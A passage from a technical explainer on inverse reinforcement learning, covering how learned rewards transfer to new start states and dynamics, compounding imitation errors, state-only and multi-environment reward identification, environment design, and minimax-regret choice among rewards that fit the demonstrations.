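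This restriction is severe because no reward in this safe set can represent giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, as a walker does when passing a snack bar on the way to a good restaurant. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that IRL from expert recordings alone becomes more like behaviour cloning and shares its limitations. Knowing where an alternative action leads removes the restriction for that action, provided it leads somewhere different from the expert's choice.

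### A new start state

Now suppose the agent starts in S2, a state the expert could not reach from S. A short route leads to G through X, and a long route leads there through states A and B. The learned reward correctly assigns 0 to S2, A and B, so its only error is assigning 0 to X instead of −10.

| Route from S2 | Value under the learned reward | Value under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| X, then G | $0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$ | $0.9 \times (-10) + 0.81 \times 10 = -0.9$ |
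| A, B, then G | $0.729 \times 10 = 7.29$ | $7.29$ |

An agent planning with the learned reward takes the short route and loses $7.29 - (-0.9) = 8.19$. If the true value of X were −100, the loss would be 89.19. Every in-distribution score would stay the same, because an optimal expert starting in S goes straight to G in either case.

This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate (2023), who write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is trivial to guarantee transfer to any distribution of start states. They argue that if two rewards have the same optimal policies in an environment, changing where the agent starts does not alter that.

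The explanation is that their analysis assumes a learner with unlimited data who knows the expert's policy, and a policy specifies what to do in every state. They treat an optimal expert as a function that lists the best actions in each state, including states the expert would never enter on an ordinary trip. In the example, such a learner would know that the expert takes the long route from S2. That choice is optimal only if $0.9x + 8.1 \le 7.29$, or $x \le -0.9$, which rules out the learned value of 0. Values of −1 and −10 both still fit, but the remaining ambiguity is harmless because they lead the agent the same way from every state.

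Finite demonstrations do not provide that knowledge, even if the expert could reach every state, as Skalse and Abate also assume. If we add a road from S to S2, an optimal expert will still go straight to G and never show what it would do in S2.

Lazzati and colleagues make the same distinction by defining two sets of rewards. One contains the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal in every state. The other, usually larger, contains those that make it optimal from the training start states. They prove that data covering only part of the environment cannot identify the smaller set. They argue that a learner who will use the reward from the same start states doesn't need it, because an agent that behaves optimally from those states never reaches the states where the two sets differ. If the start states change, this argument fails and the learner needs the smaller set.

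### Small errors that compound

A learner can also reach unfamiliar states through its own mistakes. The best-known analysis, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), showed that the errors of a behaviour-cloned policy compound, giving a bound on regret that grows with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, the task lasts $T$ steps, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. At each step, the clone has at most about an $\varepsilon$ chance of leaving the expert's path for the first time. It may then reach states where it learned nothing and do badly for all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. Over $T$ steps, this adds a loss of at most $T^2\varepsilon$. With one error per 1,000 steps and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 10. If the clone could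 always return to the path at once, the extra loss would be closer to 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems produce quadratic growth, so the bound cannot be improved in general. They then show that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$ if the learner has a low error rate $\varepsilon$ in the states that it visits itself. Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with the expert in control of every step and hands over one more step at a time to the learner. Each handover adds at most $u$ to the total cost, and only when the learner and the expert choose different actions.

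To achieve a low error rate there, they proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), which retrains the learner on the expert's answers in states the learner has visited. It helps most when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, because $u$ is then small. If one mistake ruins the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that a clone trained with logarithmic loss can avoid it if the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same rule at every time step. The number of demonstrations it needs then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, and querying the expert does not improve on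 this without additional assumptions about the policies. They also show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert randomises.

How badly errors compound also depends on the environment. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that compounding is fairly mild when states and actions are discrete. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, it can be exponential, and the paper cites evidence that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. The cause of compounding is also uncertain. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that a clone's losses depended strongly on task length, while DAgger's depended on it less. The paper suggests that the main reason may be that the policy class cannot represent the expert, rather than a shortage of data.

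So quadratic growth is a worst case and shouldn't be used as a forecast. The practical warning in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, is more secure. Low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy encounters. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard way to reduce this problem.

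A learner with a reward has an advantage over a clone here because it can plan a way back. In the example, an agent that slips from S into X will leave for G whether it values X at 0 or −10. Leaving is best for every $x$ below 1, so the upper limit on $x$ from the expert's choice is enough to guarantee recovery. But if two ways back lead through other states the expert never visited, the learned reward gives no reliable basis for choosing between them.

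Asking the expert for help is also useful when learning a reward. If the agent reaches S2 and the expert says to take the long route, the agent learns from that one answer that $x \le -0.9$ and avoids the loss of 8.19.

### Seeking out wrongly high rewards

New start states and mistakes lead the learner to states the expert never visited. Optimisation can also steer it towards those states if their learned reward is high only because there is no data on them.

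A state with zero true reward might lie fifty steps from S along an empty road. A flexible reward model, such as a neural network, has to assign it some reward and might assign 100. As shown above, the expert's behaviour allows anything up to about 175. Under the learned reward, going there from S and staying would be worth about 5.2, less than the 9 for going to G, so the expert still looks optimal and training regret is zero. But if the agent starts one step away from that state, going there and staying is worth 900 under the learned reward, so the agent will go there and stay forever, earning no true reward.

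A planner favors states whose rewards are overestimated, so such errors do not cancel out in its choices. Suppose a hundred unvisited states all have a true reward of 0, and the learned values differ from it by independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The expected error in each state is zero, but the highest learned value will typically be about 2.5, and a planner that can reach all hundred states equally easily will choose that one. The expected overestimate grows with the number of states the planner can choose from.

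The danger is greatest in states the expert could not reach, because the expert's behaviour places no upper limit on the reward there. According to Lazzati and colleagues, the usual response in reinforcement learning from fixed data is pessimism, meaning that the learner assigns low value to options the data don't cover well.

### When the demonstrations over-represent some states

So far the expert has chosen which states appear in the data, so avoiding X was evidence about X. In practice, someone else may choose them. In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why the states in a dataset may not follow the expert's own occupancy measure. For example, a teacher may concentrate on the hardest parts of a task, or supply separate examples of states and actions instead of whole trajectories. If a teacher chose the states, the absence of X is not evidence of whether the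 expert would avoid it.

Many IRL methods look for a policy that visits states and actions as often as the demonstrations do. Doko and colleagues show that such methods can fail even when the demonstrations cover every state. Their example has two states. In the first, the expert takes an action that usually keeps it there but occasionally moves it to the second, where it stays. Another action moves it to the second state immediately. The dataset contains one correct demonstration from each state. A behaviour clone copies these and acts correctly in both states, whereas a method that matches frequencies infers that the expert spends equal time in both.

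For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the chance of dropping out is 1 per cent. The expert then spends about 9.2 discounted steps in the initial state, but the estimate from the data is 5. LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning) minimises the largest mismatch in these totals. It would choose the wrong action about 8 per cent of the time, purely to leave the initial state sooner, and would spend only 5.5 discounted steps there. If only that state has a reward, the learner loses about 40 per cent of the expert's value.

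Doko and colleagues proposed ROIL, which considers every policy that agrees with the demonstrated actions and minimises the largest regret against any of them. It does not use the frequencies. They tested it on a 40-by-40 grid. When the data came from the expert's own trajectories, LPAL performed very well. When a random policy chose the states and the expert supplied only the actions, LPAL and the other frequency-matching methods worked poorly, and more data did not necessarily help. ROIL worked well in both cases. The simulated environments were small, and Doko and colleagues leave continuous states and actions to future work.

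Genuine frequencies do contain information, though, and basic ROIL cannot use it. In another of their examples, the start state has two exits, one to a state with a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to a state with a reward of −1 per step forever. The dataset shows the expert in the good state many times but never at the start. LPAL can infer which exit the expert took. ROIL takes each exit half the time because the data include no expert action at the start state. At a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 0 on average, while the expert earns 9. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the demonstrations were collected before deciding whether a missing state is evidence.

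### Rare visits by a noisy expert

An entropy-regularised expert takes every action with positive probability, so in a finite environment, unlimited recordings would eventually include its choices in every state it can reach. The data would then satisfy Skalse and Abate's assumption for those states. They would still lack choices from states the expert cannot reach and from null sets in continuous spaces.

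However, a limited set of recordings may still provide very little evidence. Suppose the expert in S has $\alpha = 1$, and an observer knows every part of the expert's reward except $x$. The expert's preference for G over X is $0.9(10 - V(X))$, where $V(X)$ is the value of being in X and is close to $x + 9$ when $x$ is well below zero. The probability of entering X is then roughly $e^{-0.9(1-x)}$, so entry becomes about 2.5 times rarer with each further point of penalty.

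| Reward per step in X | How often the expert enters X from S |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 39 times in 100 |
| −5 | about once in 220 |
| −10 | about once in 20,000 |
| −15 | about once in 1.8 million |

A hundred recorded trips without a visit to X would rule out the learned value of 0 and prevent the mistake in S2. They would hardly help to distinguish −5 from −10, since such a record has a 64 per cent chance of occurring if $x$ is −5 and a 99.5 per cent chance if it is −10. The difference matters if the long route also carries a penalty. Suppose A is worth −6, so that the long route is worth 1.89. An agent that values X at −5 expects 3.6 from the short route and takes it. If the true value is −10, it gets −0.9, which is 2.79 less than the long route would have given.

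The number of recordings needed to see a rare state even once follows from a simple calculation. If a trip includes the state with probability $\rho$, then an observer who wants to see it with probability $1-\delta$ needs about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\left(1/(1-\rho)\right)}$$

trips. Lazzati and colleagues obtain a term of this form in their bounds for a deterministic expert, where $\rho$ is the probability of the rarest state and action that the expert's policy ever produces. Their proof doesn't cover an entropy-regularised expert, but the counting works the same way for any expert whose trips are independent. When X is worth −10, a 95 per cent chance of seeing one visit takes about 60,000 trips, and one visit says little about how often the expert would stay in X or move on.

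If the expert never visits state X in the demonstrations, lowering its reward $x$ always improves the fit, because a lower reward makes X's absence more likely. The best-fitting $x$ is therefore as low as the method permits, so the estimate depends on the designer's choice of limit or prior.

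## Which demonstrations or restrictions make a reward transfer?

A shaping term that depends on the next state does no harm under new dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. But if the learned reward is a table with one number for each state and action, any shaping in it is an average over the next states that were likely in training. When actions later lead elsewhere, that average is out of date and can change which policy is optimal. Researchers have tried to prevent this by restricting the rewards a method can return or by recording the expert in more than one environment.

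Both approaches aim to recover the true reward up to an added constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their earlier proof that, when a set of dynamics allows every transition probability to vary a little, a learned reward transfers to the whole set without error only if it equals the true reward plus a constant.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a learned reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a stated set. Such a reward therefore transfers with zero regret throughout the set. They study the case where both the true reward and any reward the method may return depend only on the current state.

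Suppose a state-only reward $\hat r(s)$ explains an entropy-regularised expert whose true reward is $r(s)$. The two must differ by a shaping term, so for some potential $\Phi$ and every action $a$,

$$\hat r(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\Phi(s')\right] - \Phi(s).$$

Only the expectation term could depend on the action, so the average potential of the next state must be the same for every action. If transitions are deterministic, all states reachable in one step from $s$ must have the same potential.

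Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Their decomposability condition requires all states to be linked. The potential is then the same in every state, and the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. Conversely, they prove that if the true reward is state-only, a learned reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only too.

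The cat's two rooms satisfy the condition, because from the hall it can stay there or go to the kitchen. A chess piece that must move one square up, down or sideways does not, because every move changes the colour of its square, so only squares of the same colour are linked. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of 10 on black squares and 0 on white ones adds 9 to the reward of each white square and subtracts 10 from that of each black one, without changing the piece's behaviour. If the rules later allow the piece to stay still, a planner using this reward will favour waiting on a white square. Allowing the expert to stay still during training would have prevented this error.

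The theorem's statement does not assume deterministic dynamics, but the step from equal averages to equal potentials requires them. For example, a machine with disconnected buttons moves at random among its states whatever the operator presses. Any state can follow any other, so the decomposability condition holds. But all the buttons are equally good under every state-only reward, so the operator's choices give no information about the reward.

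Such cases are unusual because, with $|A|$ actions, equal averages impose $|A|-1$ equations on the potential in each state, which is normally enough to make it constant. Fu and colleagues tested their method in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, which gives 48 equations for the potential's 16 values. The state-only reward matched the true one up to a constant. It still produced optimal behaviour after they changed the dynamics, while an unrestricted reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

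Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy against a classifier that is trained to distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's. The classifier's score combines a reward $g(s)$ with a shaping term $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, which can represent the shaping needed for the fit so that $g$ doesn't have to. They show that when the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the value function, each up to an additive constant. A classifier without this structure recovers only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is the myopic reward described earlier.

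The restriction does less for a strictly optimal expert, since Ng and Russell's inequalities were already about state-only rewards.

Restricting the reward to states also excludes any true reward that depends on the action. Suppose a commuter can reach the next floor by stairs or by lift, and hates stairs. If both lead to the same landing, every state-only reward gives them equal value and predicts that the commuter takes the stairs half the time. This error is visible in the demonstrations, because the commuter takes the stairs less often than that. But if the stairs lead to a separate landing, a state-only reward can fit the behaviour by penalising that landing. It will then wrongly penalise taking the lift if the lift starts stopping there. The restriction can reduce performance even without a shift. In one simulated running task, Fu and colleagues' state-only reward produced about half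 the score of their unrestricted one.

### Recording the expert in a second environment

A second environment can determine the potential without restricting the reward. In the earlier example, the cat's true reward in the hall is 1 for resting and 0 for walking. Suppose someone locks the door between the rooms, so that a cat in the hall stays there whether it rests or pushes at the door. Suppose also that pushing earns 0, as walking did. The future is the same after either action, so the cat's choice depends only on the immediate rewards. With $\alpha = 1$, it rests about 73 per cent of the time.

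The shaped reward for the same cat was 0.5 for resting in the hall and 13 for walking. It fits the demonstrations from the open house perfectly, but it predicts that the cat will rest only about once in 270,000 steps when the hall is locked. Watching the cat in the locked hall for a few minutes would rule this reward out.

The locked hall rules out every potential that isn't constant. In the open house, a potential of $x$ in the hall and $y$ in the kitchen changes the reward for resting in the hall by $0.9x - x$ and the reward for walking by $0.9y - x$. The cat's choices in the locked hall determine the difference between the two rewards, so both must change by the same amount, which requires $y = x$.

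Cao and colleagues, and Rolland and colleagues in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition for two experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics $P_0$ and $P_1$. In the form that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use, it is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix} E - \gamma P_0 & E - \gamma P_1 \end{bmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

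Each block has a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state. The matrix $E$ copies a state's potential to all its actions, while $P_0$ and $P_1$ average the potential over next states. The columns of each block therefore span all the shaping terms for one environment. If the two environments shared no shaping terms, the rank would be $2|S|$. They always share the constant terms, and the condition requires that they share no others. The observer can then recover the true reward up to a constant.

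### When two environments are nearly alike

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both experts' policies exactly. With finite demonstrations, the condition is not enough to make a reward transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with two environments that satisfy the condition, even though a reward with the wrong sign nearly fits both experts.

Finite data from each environment confines the learned reward to a band around the true reward. The band is narrow in directions that affect behaviour and unbounded in shaping directions. If the bands from two environments cross at a wide angle, they overlap only near the true reward and its constant shifts. The rank condition also holds when the bands are almost parallel, but the overlap then extends much further from those rewards.

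Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the condition with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair. For the shaping terms of two environments, the first angle is always zero because both include the constants. The second, $\theta_2$, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

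If the gap of the learned reward is at most $\hat\varepsilon$ for both experts, their theorem guarantees that its regret under any dynamics is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ describe how closely differences in reward correspond to differences in behaviour. The proof first shows that if the gap in one environment is small, the learned reward is within $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}$ of some shaped version of the true reward. If this holds in both environments, then by trigonometry the distance from the learned reward to the true reward plus some constant is at most $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}\,/\sin(\theta_2/2)$. Regret is at most the square of that distance, divided by $2\eta$, which gives the formula.

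The bound worsens quickly as the environments become more alike. It is 66 times larger at an angle of 10 degrees than at a right angle, and about 6,600 times larger at 1 degree. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency, for example because the agent may start anywhere. This assumption rules out the problem of missing data, so the theorem concerns only rewards that are equivalent under the training dynamics.

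The constants are too large for the formula to help in planning an experiment. For an entropy-regularised expert, the bound contains the factor

$$|A|^{2+H}\exp\left(\frac{2R_{\max}H}{\alpha}\right), \qquad H = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. Consider an environment with two states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a uniform start, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$. Even at a right angle, the full formula multiplies $\hat\varepsilon$ by about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$. A different regulariser, Tsallis entropy, removes the exponential factor but still gives about $3.5 \times 10^{12}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are sufficient conditions for the worst case, and leave open whether the constants can be improved.

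Their experiment is more encouraging. They used a grid where wind can push the agent one cell further than intended, and recorded one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. They varied the chance of a push from 1 to 100 per cent and the number of demonstrations per expert from a thousand to a million. They tested the learned reward in a south wind, and in still air with the actions permuted. With stronger winds, the second principal angle increased, and the learned reward was closer to the true one and transferred better to both test environments.

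The angle depends only on the dynamics and the discount factor, so an experimenter with a model of both environments can calculate it before recording any demonstrations. For more than two experts, the theorem uses only the pair with the largest second angle, so it may underestimate what the experts reveal together. For a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee transfer only to dynamics close to the training ones.

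### Choosing where to record the expert

If demonstrations are harder to obtain than changes to the environment, choosing the environments carefully makes sense. According to Villin and colleagues, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) showed that a learner that chooses the tasks can identify the expert's reward, provided it sees the expert's full policy in each one. The paper also gives an upper bound on the number of mistakes the learner makes when an adversary chooses the tasks.

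Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where they expect the current reward estimate to perform worst. They report that in experiments this gave more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at random, but that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

Their own method measures how much each environment could reveal. They assume an entropy-regularised expert with a known $\alpha$ and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The information from dynamics $P$ is the matrix

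$$\mathcal{H}_P = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A(\tau)A(\tau)^\top\right],$$

where $\tau$ is one of the expert's trajectories. The vector $A(\tau)$ adds up, over its steps, how much more of each feature the chosen action leads to than the expert's average choice would. For any direction $v$ in which the weights might change, $v^\top \mathcal{H}_P v$ measures how sensitive the expert's behaviour is to that change. It is zero for shaping terms and for rewards in states that no policy can reach, so the measure covers both causes of failure after a shift.

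A single choice between two actions provides information about the difference in their rewards in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the expert chooses the first. An expert who takes each action half the time therefore provides about 25 times as much information per choice as one who takes the same action 99% of the time.

Let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be the total information after $k$ rounds of demonstrations. The information gain from recording the expert next under $P$ is

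$$g_k(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top \mathcal{H}_P v}{v^\top \mathcal{H}_k v},$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions about which $\mathcal{H}_k$ contains some information. A large gain means that behaviour under $P$ depends heavily on some aspect of the reward that earlier demonstrations barely revealed. Errors in that aspect would also harm an agent deployed under $P$. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is reasonably accurate, regret under $P$ is at most the gain multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the amount of data. The environment with the largest gain is therefore the one with the weakest transfer guarantee, and the best one to record in next.

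Calculating the gain requires the true reward, because the expert's behaviour depends on it. The method therefore first records the expert in each available environment in turn, until its estimate is good enough to compare the environments. It then repeatedly picks the environment with the largest estimated gain.

After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, and provided the first phase uses no more than half the rounds and $m$ is not too large, their Theorem 3.7 bounds the regret under any dynamics $P$ by

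$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\right) + \mathcal{O}\left(g_\perp(P)\,B^2\right).$$

$d_U$ counts the independent directions in the reward that the available environments can reveal. $d_\star$ is a related number that also accounts for randomness in the transitions, and $B$ limits the size of the reward weights. The first term is inversely proportional to the total number of demonstrations. It doesn't grow with the number of available environments, because the second phase can ignore redundant ones.

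The second term is a bias that does not depend on $n$ or $m$. The quantity $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly behaviour under $P$ depends on directions in the reward that none of the training environments can reveal. An observer who sees the cat only in the open house cannot determine the potential, which matters once someone locks the door. Recording the cat in the open house for another year would not help, because removing the bias requires adding an environment that reveals the missing direction.

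### How much the choice of environment helped

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each training set contained 10 environments with deterministic dynamics, and each method received 100 expert trajectories. They aimed to make every pair of environments equally different in the "uniformly diverse" sets, and mixed similar environments with isolated ones in the "arbitrarily diverse" sets. They measured the largest regret over 1,000 unseen environments with random dynamics. The table gives this regret multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

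| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the first round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL in each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One robust policy imitating experts from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
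| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the uniformly diverse sets, most of the improvement came from using several environments. Recording the expert in each environment in a fixed rotation reduced regret from 18.18 to 3.15, and active selection reduced it only slightly further. Active selection helped more on the arbitrarily diverse sets, where regret was about a third lower than with the fixed rotation.

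The first phase was unnecessary in these tests, although the proof requires it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may begin with environments that reveal something new on its own, and they leave a proof without the first phase to future work.

The most awkward result for IRL is that the cloned policy did better than the reward learned in one environment, on both kinds of set. By the usual argument for IRL, the reward should have done better, because a new policy was planned from it for each unseen environment, while the cloned policy was used unchanged.

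This is partly because planning uses the whole reward, including the part that the demonstrations did not determine. Villin and colleagues' procedure sets that part to zero, which is a reasonable convention but still a guess. Under new dynamics, the planner optimizes the guess as if it reflected the expert's aims, and may give up real reward as a result. A cloned policy does not adapt to the new dynamics, but it also does not pursue a guessed potential. Learning a reward is therefore not automatically safer than copying a policy, even when the agent can plan perfectly in the new environment.

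The result doesn't show that clones generally transfer better. The unseen dynamics were random and unrelated to the training dynamics, whereas a real change often leaves most of an environment unchanged. The score was the worst of 1,000 cases, so the learned reward may have done better in typical ones. The method could also assign any reward to any state-action pair, and a justified restriction on the reward might have helped.

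The losses were also small. Before multiplication by 100, they were 0.15 for the clone and 0.18 for the learned reward on the uniformly diverse sets. The experiment limits the size of the reward so that its average entry is at most 0.1. At that limit, a loss of 0.18 is about two steps' average reward in a 100-step task. The table also combines both causes of failure, since a training environment may have contained states that the expert could not reach.

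A second experiment used sets of 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid, with rewards for waiting at any of three goals. When mazes were selected actively from the first round, 20 trajectories were enough to reach the regret that the fixed rotation reached with 100. The selected mazes often had walls blocking every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that the reward is the same in all the squares the expert can reach. As with the locked hall, the expert's behaviour is informative because the usual goal is out of reach.

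All these environments were small enough for exact planning, and Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. Their guarantee also includes an extra error term if the expert's randomness differs from the level they assume.

### When the target environment is known

Sometimes the designer knows where the reward will be used and can collect data there, but has no expert to record. For this case, Hao and colleagues combine expert demonstrations from a source environment with ordinary transitions from the target environment.

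They deal with reward ambiguity by convention. The designer picks an anchor policy $\mu$ and specifies its average reward $g(s)$ in every state. For example, a doctor might set the immediate reward of giving no treatment to zero. Averaging Cao and colleagues' formula for the possible rewards over the anchor policy gives

$$v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu,\, s' \sim P}\left[v(s')\right] = g(s) - \alpha \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\log \pi_E(a \mid s).$$

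This gives one linear equation and one unknown $v(s)$ per state, and the system has exactly one solution. The convention therefore selects a single reward, but that reward transfers reliably only if the anchor is correct.

For the cat, setting the reward for walking to 0 in both rooms recovers the true table. Setting the reward for resting to 0 in both rooms instead gives 8 for walking from the hall to the kitchen and −11 for walking back. This second reward ranks policies correctly in the open house, but a planner using it in the locked hall would push at the door forever. Hao and colleagues say they study estimation after someone has chosen the anchor and do not try to resolve the ambiguity.

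A modular procedure estimates the source reward, then treats it as fixed while planning for the target, so any error left from fitting the source equations passes directly into the target's reward. Hao and colleagues' coupled estimator solves the source and target equations together. A poor fit leaves a discrepancy in the source equations that indicates how far the error has shifted the target equations, and the joint solution cancels this shift to first order. Errors from estimating the dynamics of either environment remain, and Hao and colleagues don't claim that coupling is better in every finite sample.

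The guarantees also assume good coverage. The target data must include the states and actions that the best target policy would use. For the coupled estimator, the source data must include them too, and the expert must sometimes take the actions that the anchor policy takes. Demonstrations alone don't determine which of the equivalent rewards to use or ensure this coverage, so the guarantees depend on the anchor to select a reward and on the assumption that no needed data is missing.

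Hao and colleagues compared the two estimators in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. They created the target by changing how patients' conditions change over time, the discount factor and the entropy term. The target data contained 25,000 episodes. The table shows results with 2,500 source episodes and the weakest entropy regularisation they tested in the target.

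| Measure in the target environment | Modular | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in action values | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Squared error in state values | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 |

Coupling removed about 92 per cent of the error in state values but less than 2 per cent of the regret. At the two stronger levels of regularisation, it reduced regret by about 4 and 1 per cent. Regret fell much less than value error because a policy depends only on how actions compare within a state, so an error that shifts all their values equally doesn't change the policy. The coupled estimator would therefore greatly help someone who needs to predict how well patients will do, but would add little for someone who only needs a treatment policy.

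A variant that started from the modular solution and then learned a joint correction had the same regret as the coupled estimator (0.168), but about four times the squared error in its reward (18.6 versus 4.8).

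## How should a learner choose when several rewards still fit?

Extra environments and restrictions on the reward shrink the set of rewards that fit, but several usually remain, and a method can return all of them. Lazzati and colleagues credit Metelli and colleagues with proposing in 2021 that IRL should estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, and choose a single reward later. The learner still needs a rule for turning that set into a policy, and different rules can lead to opposite actions.

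### What incomplete data do to the set

To check whether a reward fits, a learner must know where the actions the expert didn't take would have led. Metelli and co-authors assumed the learner could explore to find out. When the learner has only fixed recordings, the dynamics remain unknown for states and actions the recordings don't cover. Lazzati and colleagues therefore bound the feasible set, which contains the rewards that fit, between two other sets. The inner set contains the rewards that fit under all dynamics consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one.

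In the earlier example, the expert goes from S to G, where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Suppose an observer has never seen where the other road from S leads. If all other unvisited states have reward 0, rewards of −10, 0 or 1 for state X belong to the inner set, because no state can then have a higher value than G. A reward of 2 for X belongs only to the outer set. It fits if the road loops back to S, but not if the road leads to X, because staying at X would then be better than going to G.

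Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO also allows for errors in the estimated dynamics by shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer one. With high probability, the true feasible set then lies between them. An evaluator can then classify any proposed reward as fitting, not fitting, or undecided given the data. More trips by the same expert along the same roads will not settle every undecided case.

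### Picking one reward and trusting it

Now suppose the agent starts in S2 and knows every reward except $x$, the reward per step in X. The short route to G passes through X, while the long route passes through A and B, where the reward is zero. The learner considers three values of $x$ and assigns them probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 per cent.

| Reward in X | Probability | Value of short route | Value of long route | Regret of short route | Regret of long route |
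|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10% | −0.9 | 7.29 | 8.19 | 0 |
| 0 | 60% | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 30% | 9 | 7.29 | 0 | 1.71 |

The short route is better whenever $x$ is above −0.9. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one. In this example, a method that picks $x = 0$ or $x = 1$ sends the agent through X, and one that picks $x = −10$ sends it along the long route.

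Maximum-margin methods choose the reward that makes the expert's behaviour beat the alternatives by the largest margin. From S, going straight to G beats going through X by $0.9 - 0.9x$. This margin is largest at $x = -10$, so the agent takes the long route from S2. Ng and Russell's version also subtracts a penalty for large rewards. If that penalty exceeds 0.9 per unit of reward, the method picks $x = 0$, and the agent drives through X. Lazzati and Metelli describe margin maximisation as a heuristic that makes imitation easier, but imitating the expert from S gives no reason to use it to choose a route from S2.

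Maximum-entropy IRL adjusts the reward until the predicted visits match the expert's. If the expert could have visited X but never did, a lower $x$ always fits better, so the final value depends on when the optimiser stops. If the expert could not have reached X, training leaves $x$ at its starting value, and the agent's route depends on how the programmer initialised the reward.

### Preparing for the worst case

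Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy whose largest regret over the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{R \in \mathcal{F}}\left[\max_{\pi'} J_{M'}(\pi'; R) - J_{M'}(\pi; R)\right].$$

In the example, the largest possible regret is 8.19 for the short route and 1.71 for the long route, so an agent that must commit to one route takes the long one. An agent that can randomise does slightly better. If it takes the short route with probability $p$, its largest possible regret is the greater of $8.19p$ and $1.71(1-p)$. This is lowest when the two are equal, at about $p = 0.17$, where the regret is 1.41.

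The regret rule differs from maximising the lowest possible value, which is another common meaning of "worst case". The short route's lowest value is −0.9, so a learner maximising the lowest value never takes it, even as part of a random choice. That rule ignores the 1.71 that the learner gives up by taking the long route if X is pleasant, whereas the regret rule counts it as a loss.

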